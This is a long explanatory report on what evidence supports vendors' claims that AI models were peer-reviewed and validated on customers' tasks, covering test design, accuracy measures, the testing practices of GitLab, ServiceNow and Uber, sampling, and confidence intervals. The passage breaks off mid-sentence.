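# Peer review and validation of AI models on customers' tasks before release: what counts as adequate evidence

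## What the claim "reviewed and validated" asserts

Validating an artificial intelligence (AI) model means gathering evidence that it does what a stated use requires. Developers do some of this work before release, and sellers then often tell buyers that peers reviewed the model and that the company validated it on representative customer use cases. These products include language models, which write text in reply to text, and agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using other software. They also include predictive models, which produce a score or a warning. A bank may use one to estimate which loans will fail, and a hospital may use one to identify patients whose condition is about to worsen.

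The developer is the organisation that builds the model. The vendor, sometimes the same organisation, sells a tool built on the model. The customer buys and uses the tool, usually without having seen the tests. There is no common standard yet for what a company must do before it makes the claim. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

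### Validation, review and the system under test

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) takes its definitions of both from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the requirements of a particular use. For example, an insurer might order an assistant to answer policyholders' questions about home insurance claims, and specify that every answer must arrive within five seconds and cite a clause of the policy. An engineer could verify both points without knowing anything about insurance, and the assistant could pass even if it cited the wrong clause.

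Validation therefore requires knowledge of the use, its setting and the organisation's needs, and a developer about to release a general-purpose model has little of this knowledge. NIST observes that developers understand the model in depth but are unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know their requirements but lack the technical insight. A vendor that claims to have validated a model before release has to say how it learned about customers' work.

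The meaning of "validation" also varies by industry. For US banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes critical review of a model's design and construction as part of validation, but it does not cover generative or agentic AI. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was still inviting comment on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI.

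Peer review is critical examination of a model, or of the evidence about it, by competent people who did not produce it. Banks use a demanding form of it that the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge". The reviewers need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A company can meet even these requirements with its own staff.

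In an independent evaluation, people who have no stake in the result and don't need the vendor's approval design a test, run it and report the results. This produces new evidence, whereas a peer reviewer can work entirely from the vendor's documents. Many arrangements fall between the vendor's own tests and independent ones. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places contracted evaluators, who are outsiders paid by the company, in this middle group. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, would have auditors disclose such financial ties and set their own criteria, so that they do more than confirm an approach the company has already chosen.

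Taking part in a test does not make someone an independent evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The records include no instance of Kenya running a model. The paper treats evaluators as independent only if they can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat the tests, and can keep doing so over time. By that standard, customers who lend a vendor their records for a test before release have contributed data to the vendor's own evaluation rather than evaluated the model independently.

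The meaning of "reviewed and validated" also depends on what the vendor tested. A model is one part of a tool, which also includes the instructions that accompany every question (the prompt), any search of the customer's documents for passages to answer from (retrieval), settings such as how long the model may reason, and the people who check the output. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the supporting software the "harness". A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness. The token limit also affects results. OpenAI notes that in a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the higher limit.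 A score therefore applies to the particular combination tested, and two customers who buy the same model may end up with tools of quite different quality.

### Four measures of a tool that flags cases

Many tools make a yes-or-no decision about each case, and four measures describe how well they do it. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers routine questions itself and flags the ones that need a human claims handler. Of 1,000 questions, 50 need one.

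| | Needs a handler | Does not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags the question | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Assistant answers alone | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves alone, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The tool sends handlers about seven false alarms for every three correct alerts, despite its respectable sensitivity and specificity, because few questions need a handler. If 200 of the 1,000 questions needed a handler and the other two measures stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise to 67%. A vendor that fills its test set with questions that need a handler will therefore report a higher positive predictive value than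 a customer with few such questions will get.

Plain accuracy is misleading here. The assistant makes the right call on 895 of the 1,000 questions, but an assistant that never flagged anything would be right on 950.

The assistant scores each question for how likely it is to need a handler and flags those above a cut-off. The table shows results for only one cut-off. A lower one would catch more of the 50 but raise more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms, and the area under it equals the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common the true cases are, so it is useful for comparing models. It is much less useful for predicting how one cut-off will affect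 a handler's working day, because the single point on the curve given by the table is compatible with any AUROC from 0.72 to 0.98.

Which measure matters most depends on the purpose. The network that ran the joint exercises is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of hiring software. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates wants high sensitivity (computer scientists say "recall"), and one that wants to screen out weak candidates needs high positive predictive value ("precision"). Testers can also get different values for the same tool, as a vendor and outside researchers did with a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For tools that write free text, a grader (a person, a program or another model) must first decide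 whether each answer is correct, and the headline figure is usually the share of answers judged correct.

### The argument behind the claim

A test score describes performance on one set of cases. To get from there to "fit for our customers' use" takes further assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way to set them out, which they adapt from the theory of psychological and educational testing. They write it as

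$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference someone wants to draw. Borrowing an image from the test theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge: one failing span can invalidate the inference even if the others hold.

In the vendor's claim, M is the reported test result and I is the conclusion that the model is fit for the customers' use. A consists of five premises:

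1. The test cases resemble the customers' work and are numerous enough.
2. The score tracks what the customers need.
3. The reviewers had the access, competence and freedom to find faults.
4. The customer will run the same system in similar conditions.
5. The performance shown is good enough for what is at stake.

Suppose the vendor of the insurance assistant reports that the assistant answered 96% of test questions correctly and that peers reviewed the result. The insurer has decided that 96% would be enough. Each failure below makes only one of the five premises false.

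A test score depends on the mix of test cases. If the assistant gets 98% of questions about theft and burst pipes right but only 70% of questions about floods, and floods make up 7% of the test set, the overall score is 96%. An insurer whose customers live along a river and ask about floods half the time will get 84%, because the test's case mix (the shares of different kinds of question) is wrong for this buyer. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the statistical conditions for carrying a score over to new cases of the same kind: the test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out using them in training, they must be a random sample of the cases in question, and there must be enough of them.

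A test may have the right mix of tasks but grade the answers by the wrong standard. Suppose the grader marks an answer correct if it cites the right clause of the policy. A policyholder with a wet carpet wants to know whether to file a claim and by what date, and an answer can cite the right clause but leave out the deadline. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes two defects that a good score can hide. A test may lack content validity, meaning it covers only the part of the job that is easy to measure, or predictive validity, meaning its scores do not forecast performance in real use.

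The premise about reviewers differs from the others because reading about an assistant doesn't make it better or worse. Review substitutes for an inspection that the customer cannot carry out. Suppose the vendor put 1,000 well-chosen questions to the assistant, which timed out on 125 of them and answered 840 of the remaining 875 correctly. An analyst dropped the timeouts and reported 96%, but the figure over all 1,000 questions is 84%. Reviewers with the full logs could have caught this in an afternoon. These reviewers saw only a two-page summary, so the customer relied on a figure that nobody with access to the logs had checked.

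Even an accurate test result applies only to the system that was tested. In the vendor's test, the assistant searched a tidy library of current policies. The insurer connects it to fifteen years of scanned documents, and the search returns clauses from policies that lapsed long ago, although the model is unchanged. Banks have for years treated this hazard as distinct from a faulty model. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) traces the distinction to US guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve kept it in the 2026 text that replaced that guidance, warning that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it. The international network advises evaluators to match the prompt format, style of interaction and complexity of tasks to real use as far as is practical.

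Finally, the claim asserts that the model performs well enough for the task. If policyholders ask the assistant 50,000 questions a year and it answers 96% correctly, it gives 2,000 wrong answers. The insurer can accept that error rate for questions about office hours. But if a wrong answer convinces a family that its policy doesn't cover a ruined kitchen, and the family never files a claim, then 96% was too low a standard, and better test cases or reviewers would not have fixed that. The standard has to depend on the consequences of error, and it may differ by type of question.

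Vendors often show how their model ranks against others, when this premise requires evidence of how well it performs. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. A ranking can support a choice between two vendors without showing that either product is good enough to use.

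### Whether the conclusion is true and whether the evidence establishes it

The assistant turned out to be unfit in each of these stories, but it might have been fit. The river insurer's flood questions might have been unusually simple, and the analyst's timeouts might have come from a broken connection on the day of the test. A false premise removes the support for a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A reviewer can therefore accept a claim while rejecting the case for it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this when it agreed with a developer's conclusion about risk but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Sound evidence can also support a false conclusion, since a careful test on a fair sample can, by bad luck, give a poor model a good score.

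If the evidence shows that a tool is unfit for a customer's task, it is sensible for the customer not to use it, or to use it only for work it can do. If there is too little evidence to tell, the customer can ask the vendor for what is missing, test the tool on its own cases, or begin with uses where errors would do little harm. Rejecting the tool outright in this second case may mean losing a good product because of a badly written report.

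Thin evidence is a defect even if the tool later works well. A year of good service shows that that version of the assistant worked for that insurer. It doesn't improve the method the vendor used to decide the assistant was ready, and the vendor will probably use the same method on the next version.

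## How developers test a model on customers' tasks before release

Companies that test a model on customers' tasks usually start with stored questions, move on to past records and live inputs, and finish by giving the new version to a small share of users. Three companies have given public accounts of their own testing. GitLab sells a platform for building software, and in 2024 its AI features, called GitLab Duo, ran on models from Google and Anthropic. ServiceNow sells software that manages office work such as support requests, and tunes models for it. Uber builds predictive models for its own business, so it is both developer and customer.

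### Writing the questions and the reference answers

GitLab (2024) begins its testing with a prompt library, which pairs questions it expects users to ask with the answers it considers ideal. The library holds thousands of prompts covering dozens of uses. GitLab built it as a substitute for real traffic because, unlike some competitors, it did not use customers' data for its AI features. People wrote at least some of the questions and answers. GitLab still uses this approach, and a dedicated team maintains the framework that runs the tests, according to its page *AI Core Infra:Model Evaluation Infra*, last changed in July 2026.

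Some questions depend on specific project data, such as a request to summarise issue 123. GitLab's *Testing and Validation* explains that developers therefore run a script that creates the same sample projects with the same identification numbers every time. This makes two runs comparable, but customers' own projects are rarely as tidy as the samples.

A prompt library can reveal a model's failures only on the kinds of questions that someone at the company thought to include. GitLab says it is essential for the library to represent real use, but doesn't explain how it checked this without customers' data.

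ServiceNow has its own tests for tasks in its products, such as turning a plain-language request into a database query. A ServiceNow employee writing as navdeepgill describes the tests in a series of posts from 2025. The company also uses a model to generate training examples, some made to resemble customer data. It typically produces 10 to 20 million and keeps about 500,000. Before release, it checks the model against a "golden dataset" of reference cases, but it doesn't say where those cases come from. If they came from the same generator as the training examples, a high score would partly show that the model had learned to match the generator's imitation of customers.

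Tests built from real conversations don't necessarily reflect typical use. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from users' conversations but deliberately picks ones that earlier models handled badly. It warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Scoring a baseline and comparing candidates

GitLab next puts the same questions to several models and scores each reply by its closeness to the reference answer. It uses the scores to choose a model and as a baseline for later changes. Some of its measures compare the texts numerically, and others use a second model to judge the replies. Numerical comparison takes little compute but can miss a crucial difference between nearly identical texts, such as "file your claim by 3 May" and "file your claim by 30 May".

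ServiceNow compares its candidate models with one another and with the model already in service, then picks a primary candidate and keeps others as backups. Ranking models this way does not show whether the top candidate is good enough for the work.

A test also becomes less reliable the more often developers use it to improve a model. In navdeepgill's account, ServiceNow's engineers train a model, score it, look for weak areas, and change the training data or settings, then repeat the process until the model reaches the quality bar or stops improving. Each round fits the model more closely to those particular tests, and the score gradually stops predicting how the model will do on new cases. GitLab warns its engineers that they risk this problem, known as overfitting, when they adjust prompts.

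The usual remedy is to set aside some cases that nobody uses until the end. Neither GitLab nor ServiceNow mentions doing so. OpenAI did something similar in one safety test, which measured GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

### Looking for regressions

A regression is a task that the old version did well and the new one does badly. Regressions are common in language models because a change to one prompt can affect answers to unrelated questions. GitLab says that "many times fixing one thing breaks three others".

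GitLab's engineers test a change on a small set weighted towards the problem they want to fix, and then on a broader sample of other uses. If results improve on the target problem and don't get worse elsewhere, they put the change into production. In the order GitLab describes, they run the full library only after that, and compare the results with the previous day's. If the smaller samples miss a regression, some users may encounter it before the full test finds it.

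ServiceNow checks priority tasks, supported languages and specialised subjects. Its business units may then test the model in their own applications, a step navdeepgill marks "if applicable". Staff in these units know their products and can find faults that a general test misses, such as a change in format that breaks a later step. They may then adjust the prompt or arrange a fallback. However, they are testing on behalf of customers, whose data and habits may differ from theirs.

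A company that reports only overall scores can hide regressions, perhaps without knowing it. Suppose a library has 5,000 prompts, and the old version answers 4,000 correctly. The new version corrects 400 of the old failures but fails 300 prompts that the old one passed. The score rises from 80% to 82%, yet a customer whose work resembles those 300 prompts now has a worse tool.

Small losses can also accumulate if each release is compared only with the one before. ServiceNow's posts differ on how strictly to rule out regressions. One requires "no major regressions" for the final decision, while in another, navdeepgill lists "no regressions" among the conditions for release.

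### Backtesting on past records

In backtesting, a company runs a new model on past cases and compares its predictions with what happened. Engineers must keep the cases in chronological order, or the model will learn from events that came after the ones it has to predict. An older account by Uber describes two ways to do this. With an expanding window, engineers might train on January to June and predict July, then train on January to July and predict August. With a sliding window, they would drop the oldest month in the second round and train on February to July.

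For forecasts of quantities, Uber's data scientists often measure the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{A_t-F_t}{A_t}\right|$$

Here $A_t$ is the actual value in period $t$, $F_t$ is the forecast and $n$ is the number of periods. If a model forecasts 180 rides when there were 200, and 60 when there were 50, the errors are 10% and 20% and the MAPE is 15%.

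Uber now requires validation before production. In an October 2025 post, *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, its engineers say that backtesting finds regressions that overall measures may hide. A model might forecast well for a whole city but badly for the airport at night.

Backtesting is limited because the old system's decisions shaped the records. If an old fraud model blocked a payment, the company may never learn whether the payment was legitimate, so it can't tell whether the new model would have been right to allow it. Backtesting is also harder for language models, because the record of a conversation contains a question but often no correct answer. OpenAI instead replays past conversations to see how a new model behaves.

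A good result on old data can also make a company overconfident in a model. Uber's earlier account, *From Predictive to Generative*, reports that many teams measured only this kind of offline performance. They had little idea how their models were doing in service, and some of those models had gone stale.

### Shadow testing on live inputs

In shadow testing, the new model receives the same live inputs as the current one. Engineers record its outputs, but only the current model's outputs reach users. This can reveal missing data, slow replies and kinds of input that the stored tests lacked. The anti-fraud team at DoorDash, a delivery company, starts shadow testing with 1% of traffic and lets a model make live decisions only after this stage.

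Uber reported shadow testing on more than 75% of its critical online use cases and planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. Uber has more than 400 use cases in total, and the percentage covers only those it considers critical. It measures how widely Uber applies the test, not how many models pass.

The problems the test can find depend on what engineers compare. Uber's default automated version mainly checks for drift, meaning a change in the pattern of predictions. Suppose the current fraud model flags 2% of payments and the new one flags 6%. A drift check will detect the increase but won't show whether the new model is catching more fraud or wrongly flagging more honest customers' payments. It also won't reveal mistakes that both models make. Uber's teams can add their own checks, but this takes more work.

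Because users never see the shadow model's outputs, the test can't show how they would react. This limitation matters most for assistants and agents. A user's second question depends on the first answer, and engineers can't let a shadow agent send a real email or cancel a real order. They have to simulate everything that follows its first action, and the simulation may be wrong. Uber was still extending its safety practices to generative AI and agents when it published its account.

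Uber also gives each family of models a safety score based on four indicators:

- the share of production models that teams evaluated offline in the last 30 days
- the share of deployments that went through shadow testing
- the share of code covered by automated tests
- the share of production models with active performance monitoring

All four measure whether teams carried out the checks. A model could get full marks and still predict poorly, and Uber keeps a separate score for quality.

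### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

After these tests, Uber gives the new model a small share of real traffic and gradually increases that share. If error rates, response times or the load on its processors pass set limits, the system automatically restores the last good version. The new model's decisions first affect people at this stage, so it can reveal effects that do not appear in recordings.

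Sending a new model only a small share of traffic limits the damage it can do but makes rare faults hard to find. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and the new model makes a serious mistake on one in 5,000. At 1% of traffic, the model gets 1,000 requests a day, and there is only about an 18% chance that the mistake occurs on the first day. At full traffic, it would occur about 20 times a day.

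The automatic triggers work best for technical failures, such as an overloaded processor. A model that gives people the wrong deadline for an insurance claim may still run quickly and at low cost, so the triggers won't detect the error. Someone has to notice it, which in many uses happens weeks later. Restoring the old version then protects later customers but doesn't help anyone who has already missed a deadline.

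### Early-access customers and internal users

The leading AI laboratories sell general-purpose models to customers in almost every industry and can't write a prompt library for each. Before a launch, they let some customers and their own staff try the model on real work.

OpenAI collected feedback on real use cases from "nearly 200 trusted early-access partners" before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's longer safety document, repeats the figure. Neither passage describes how OpenAI chose the partners, what tasks they tried or how many had problems.

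Staff can use a model for longer and on more confidential work than most outsiders. OpenAI's finance team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. That is good evidence that Codex saved time, but OpenAI doesn't say how many forms it misread, which an accountant would want to know first. OpenAI's staff can also ask the people who built the model for help, an unusual advantage.

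Before allowing internal use of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions. Staff then had restricted access for a time before using it more widely as a coding agent. OpenAI says that this experience shaped the monitoring it uses for customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first outside users were a limited set of organisations in an access programme, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI introduced the internal controls because of the model's hacking skills, not to test whether it could do customers' tasks such as accounting.

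Early access can reveal problems that a laboratory would not have thought to test for, but most of what the public sees of it is praise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that customers with early access ran their own tests, and it includes "a selection" of 14 comments, all favourable. One customer said the model was the first to pass 90% on its analytics benchmark, ten points above an earlier Claude model. Another said that in blind review its lawyers found the model's contract edits as good as or better than those of its current model every time. Neither customer gives the number of cases, so readers cannot tell whether "every time" refers to a few contracts or hundreds.

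Published comments from customers who tested a model before release are some evidence of how well it works. A customer's private test is less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into training data, and a customer has good reason to find out whether a model works before paying for it. But the company that sells the model chooses who gets access and which comments to publish. If 200 customers try a model and only 20 are impressed, the company can publish sincere praise from those 20 and leave out the rest.

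Some of the people quoted also benefit from a model's success. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 includes praise from an NVIDIA vice-president, who mentions that the model runs on NVIDIA's systems. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* quotes Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, praising Fable 5's work on complex coding tasks. GitHub serves software developers, so its experience may be weak evidence of how the model performs on insurance or payroll tasks.

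Buyers may not get the model that the endorsement describes. At launch, Anthropic's safeguards passed most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One of the 14 comments praised Fable 5 for reasoning like a senior research scientist. A drug company that bought it for that reason would have received many answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

Achievements have the same weakness as endorsements when nobody counts the attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists results from prerelease testing, including three working electronic devices designed from scratch. These results show that the models can design such devices, but a customer who wants to order one also needs to know how many designs failed. A comment or an achievement would become a validation result only if someone published the tasks, the number of attempts,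 the grading method, the version tested and the failures.

### What the companies leave out

The three accounts of internal testing explain the procedures in much more detail than the results.

| | GitLab | ServiceNow | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test cases | Thousands of prompts in total, no figure for each use | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pass mark for quality | Not stated | "Defined thresholds", no figures | Not stated |
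| Candidates rejected | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who or what can stop a release | Legal team; joint go/no-go decision in urgent cases | Executives' go/no-go decision; release manager's sign-off | Automatic block in high-risk cases |

GitLab's current handbook sorts models into three cost bands for its validation reports: comparable to the current model, moderately higher (two to five times as much), and more than five times as much. The reports also cover whether answers are correct, but the handbook sets no minimum for correctness. GitLab judges the validation system mainly by turnaround time, with a target of five business days for existing suppliers. Fast reports are useful to a product team, but turnaround time doesn't measure whether past reports correctly predicted how models would perform for customers.

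The handbook also gives a product team several roles that could conflict. The team may nominate a model, builds the test data for its own feature, and is responsible for both quality and the decision to use the model. It also has a strong interest in releasing the feature. Sign-off by colleagues is worth much less if they can't refuse, and the only veto that GitLab spells out belongs to the lawyers. ServiceNow makes its quality thresholds a condition of release, but doesn't say who sets them or whether executives can waive them when a deadline is near.

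Companies have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Some of these pages were also never meant as evidence for buyers. GitLab's page about its AI validation, for example, carries a standard warning not to rely on it for purchasing decisions. But a company could publish the number of cases, the pass mark and the number of rejected models without revealing any questions. OpenAI showed that it can admit mistakes in public when it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after releasing the model. It had set up the earlier test wrongly.

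## Which test cases represent customers' use, and how many are needed

A representative test set contains the same kinds of tasks as customers' real work, in the same proportions, so a vendor that calls its test set representative has to say which customers' work it means. Statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the sampling frame. For the insurance assistant, the frame might be every question that policyholders of 40 insurers typed last year. A random sample of 500 of those questions represents those 40 insurers in that year. Extending the result to a 41st insurer, or to next year, requires further argument.

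### Whose use, over what period, and counted how

A sampling frame built from current customers leaves out people who tried the tool and gave up, and they may be the ones it worked worst for. The sampling period matters too. A sample from a dry June contains few questions about floods, and a sample from before a change in policy wording tests the model against answers that are now wrong.

The least obvious choice is whether to count questions, customers or money at stake. Suppose 100 insurers use the assistant, and one large insurer sends 60% of the questions. The assistant answers 95% of that insurer's questions correctly and 75% of the others'. Half of the money at stake depends on the 2% of questions about major losses, such as house fires, and the assistant answers only 60% of those correctly.

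| What the vendor samples | Success rate | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 87% | A question picked at random |
| Insurers | 75% | The average insurer's results |
| Money at stake | About 74% | The share of the money that rides on correct answers |

All three figures are accurate, so a vendor could publish 87% in good faith even though 99 of its 100 customers get 75%. The same problem arises inside a single company if a few heavy users type most of the questions. Sampling by user then shows how well the tool works for the typical employee, while sampling by question shows how well it handles the total workload.

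### Random, typical, hard and hand-picked cases

Only random sampling lets evaluators estimate the success rate with a known margin of error, but it can miss rare cases. If one question in 2,000 concerns a death claim, a random sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing none.

Typical cases are those that someone at the company considers ordinary. They are useful for demonstrations and for a quick check after each software change. They are a poor basis for estimating performance because people tend to imagine complete, well-worded questions and forget that a policyholder may type only "carpet wet??".

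Hard cases are good for finding faults and for separating strong models that all do well on easy work, but they exaggerate the failure rate, as in OpenAI's safety tests. Cases chosen by sales staff understate it, because salespeople learn which examples work and stop showing the others. A successful demonstration still proves that the tool can do the task at least once, which is worth knowing if the buyer thought the task impossible.

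A vendor can use all four kinds of test case if it reports the results for each kind separately, because an average across them does not represent any customer's work.

### How real requests differ from test questions

Several studies from 2026 compare test questions with what people actually ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) examines a system that retrieves pages to answer questions about things like class schedules and exam deadlines. A language model wrote one set of test questions from the documents, and a survey before launch supplied the other. The generated questions were detailed and covered the whole collection, while the survey questions were short, often a single phrase, and concentrated on a few pages. Nearly half of the survey questions needed live data or a refusal, which standard generated tests don't cover.

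The real questions, which came from the survey, were also easier in one respect, because more of them were about a few popular pages. The usual measure of such a search is how often the right page appears in the top five results. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would score 54.5% on the real questions and 23.3% on the generated ones. A vendor's score of 60% on real questions is therefore weak evidence that its search works well. Even a representative test needs a simple baseline for comparison and a separate set of questions about less popular pages.

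Rewording a task can change a model's score. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks, first with a benchmark's original problem statements and then with requests worded more like those of real users. All seven solved fewer tasks with the realistic requests. Six also cost more to run, with an average increase of 6.2%. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Realistic wording lowered scores more on some kinds of task than on others, and bug repair seems to suffer especially when the user doesn't describe the intended behaviour precisely. A model will probably score lower for a customer whose programmers write terse bug reports than it does on the benchmark.

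Test questions can also differ in subject from the questions users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations.

These studies cover a few fields, and survey answers differ from the questions people type when they have a deadline. In all of them, however, people who wrote tests without records of use produced cases that differed from actual use.

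### When the vendor has no records of use

Some vendors test without any customer data, as GitLab did. More often, some customers let the vendor use their data and others forbid it, and the refusals are unlikely to be random. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the strongest reasons to refuse and may have the most unusual documents. A sample from other customers, however large, is weak evidence of how well a model will work for them. OpenAI's tests on past conversations have a similar gap, because its sample leaves out some traffic.

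A customer that won't release its records can still tell the vendor how common each type of request is. An insurer, for example, could report that 20% of its requests are short questions and 80% involve long documents, without naming any policyholders. It could also run the vendor's test on its own computers and return only the scores, or test the model privately, as a hospital does when it tests a tool on its own cases.

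New uses have no records. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot scheme that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Most projects relied on test data specific to the application, but historical data was usually scarce. One tester had old records for a hospital's tool that summarises medical reports. Another, testing a chatbot about road safety, had a language model generate questions from the source document. This takes little work and covers the document well, but in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* the same method produced questions unlike those in the survey. *Resaro’s Bias Audit*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes a testing firm that had to construct its own "representative sample" of prompts because the tool was not yet in use. The firm could aim for variety, but it had no traffic to compare its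 sample with.

Testers sometimes ask a language model to play the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones on a scale where 0 means the two groups behave identically. On one aspect of behaviour, labelled "context" in the paper, two groups of real users differed by about 0.03 in both coding and writing. Users simulated by GPT-5.4 differed from real users by 0.30 in coding and 0.50 in writing, and the other commercial models tested did about as badly or worse. Simulated users can still reveal crashes and dead ends, but they are a weak basis for predicting how often the tool will succeed.

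Records of questions to human staff may be a better substitute. The climate study found that people ask AI models for much the same kinds of knowledge as they ask one another. An insurer without an assistant probably has years of calls and emails to its claims desk, and could test the model on a random sample of them. The similarity may not hold for insurance, because the study's examples of people questioning one another came only from Reddit. People may also ask a machine things they would be embarrassed to ask a clerk. Once the assistant is in service, the insurer can compare the questions it receives with the sample and correct the test.

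### Adjusting a score to a customer's case mix

A customer whose work differs from the test set can sometimes reweight the score to match its own mix of tasks. For example, a model might succeed on 90% of short questions and 60% of long documents. If the vendor's test has 70% short questions and 30% long documents, the overall score is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. For a customer with 20% short questions and 80% long documents, the expected score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

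In general, the reweighted score is

$$\hat p_{\text{customer}}=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the customer's work that is of kind $k$, and $\hat p_k$ is the success rate on test cases of that kind. The shares must add up to 1. The customer needs the vendor's results for each kind of case, and a vendor that publishes only the 81% makes the calculation impossible.

Reweighting can also make an estimate much less certain. Suppose the vendor tested 200 independent cases, 140 short and 60 long. The margin of error of the reweighted score, for the usual 95% confidence, is

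$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test cases of kind $k$. With the vendor's mix, the margin is about 5 points. With the customer's mix it is about 10, because 80% of the estimate now depends on only 60 long documents. The customer's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 76%.

The formula assumes that cases of one kind are equally difficult wherever they come from. If the vendor's long documents have 20 pages and the customer's have 300, the model might succeed on 40% of the customer's instead of 60%, which would make the overall rate 50%. In *RealSWE*, the models did worse on realistic requests even though the kinds of task were unchanged. Dividing the cases more finely, by length or style of wording, reduces this problem but leaves fewer test cases of each kind.

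The formula also can't estimate the success rate on work that the vendor never tested. If a tenth of the customer's cases are handwritten forms and the rest follow the 20/80 mix, the overall rate could be anywhere from 59%, if the model fails on every form, to 69%, if it reads them all correctly. The customer's mix may also change once the tool arrives, for example if staff who used to skim long documents themselves start sending all of them to the model.

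Averages can hide small groups of users in the same way. If 40 of a test's 1,000 questions are in Spanish, an assistant could answer 902 of the other 960 correctly but only 20 of the 40 in Spanish. Its overall score would be 92%, even though it got half the Spanish questions wrong. Reporting the Spanish score separately helps, but 40 questions are too few to measure it well, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Evaluators should therefore also collect extra Spanish questions, perhaps 200, while still giving Spanish a weight of only 4% in the overall score.

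### How many cases a test needs

A vendor that tests a random sample gets a slightly different score each time it draws a new one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true success rate. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent cases, the textbook interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

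With 180 successes in 200 cases, $\hat p$ is 90% and the margin is about 4 points. This is just about enough for a vendor to show a success rate of at least 85%, but not enough to show 88%.

The textbook formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model passes all 20 of its cases, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which works roughly as if the testers had added two passes and two failures. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 cases, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is small compared with the errors that come from treating related cases as independent.

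Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates how many independent cases a test needs for a given margin at 95% confidence:

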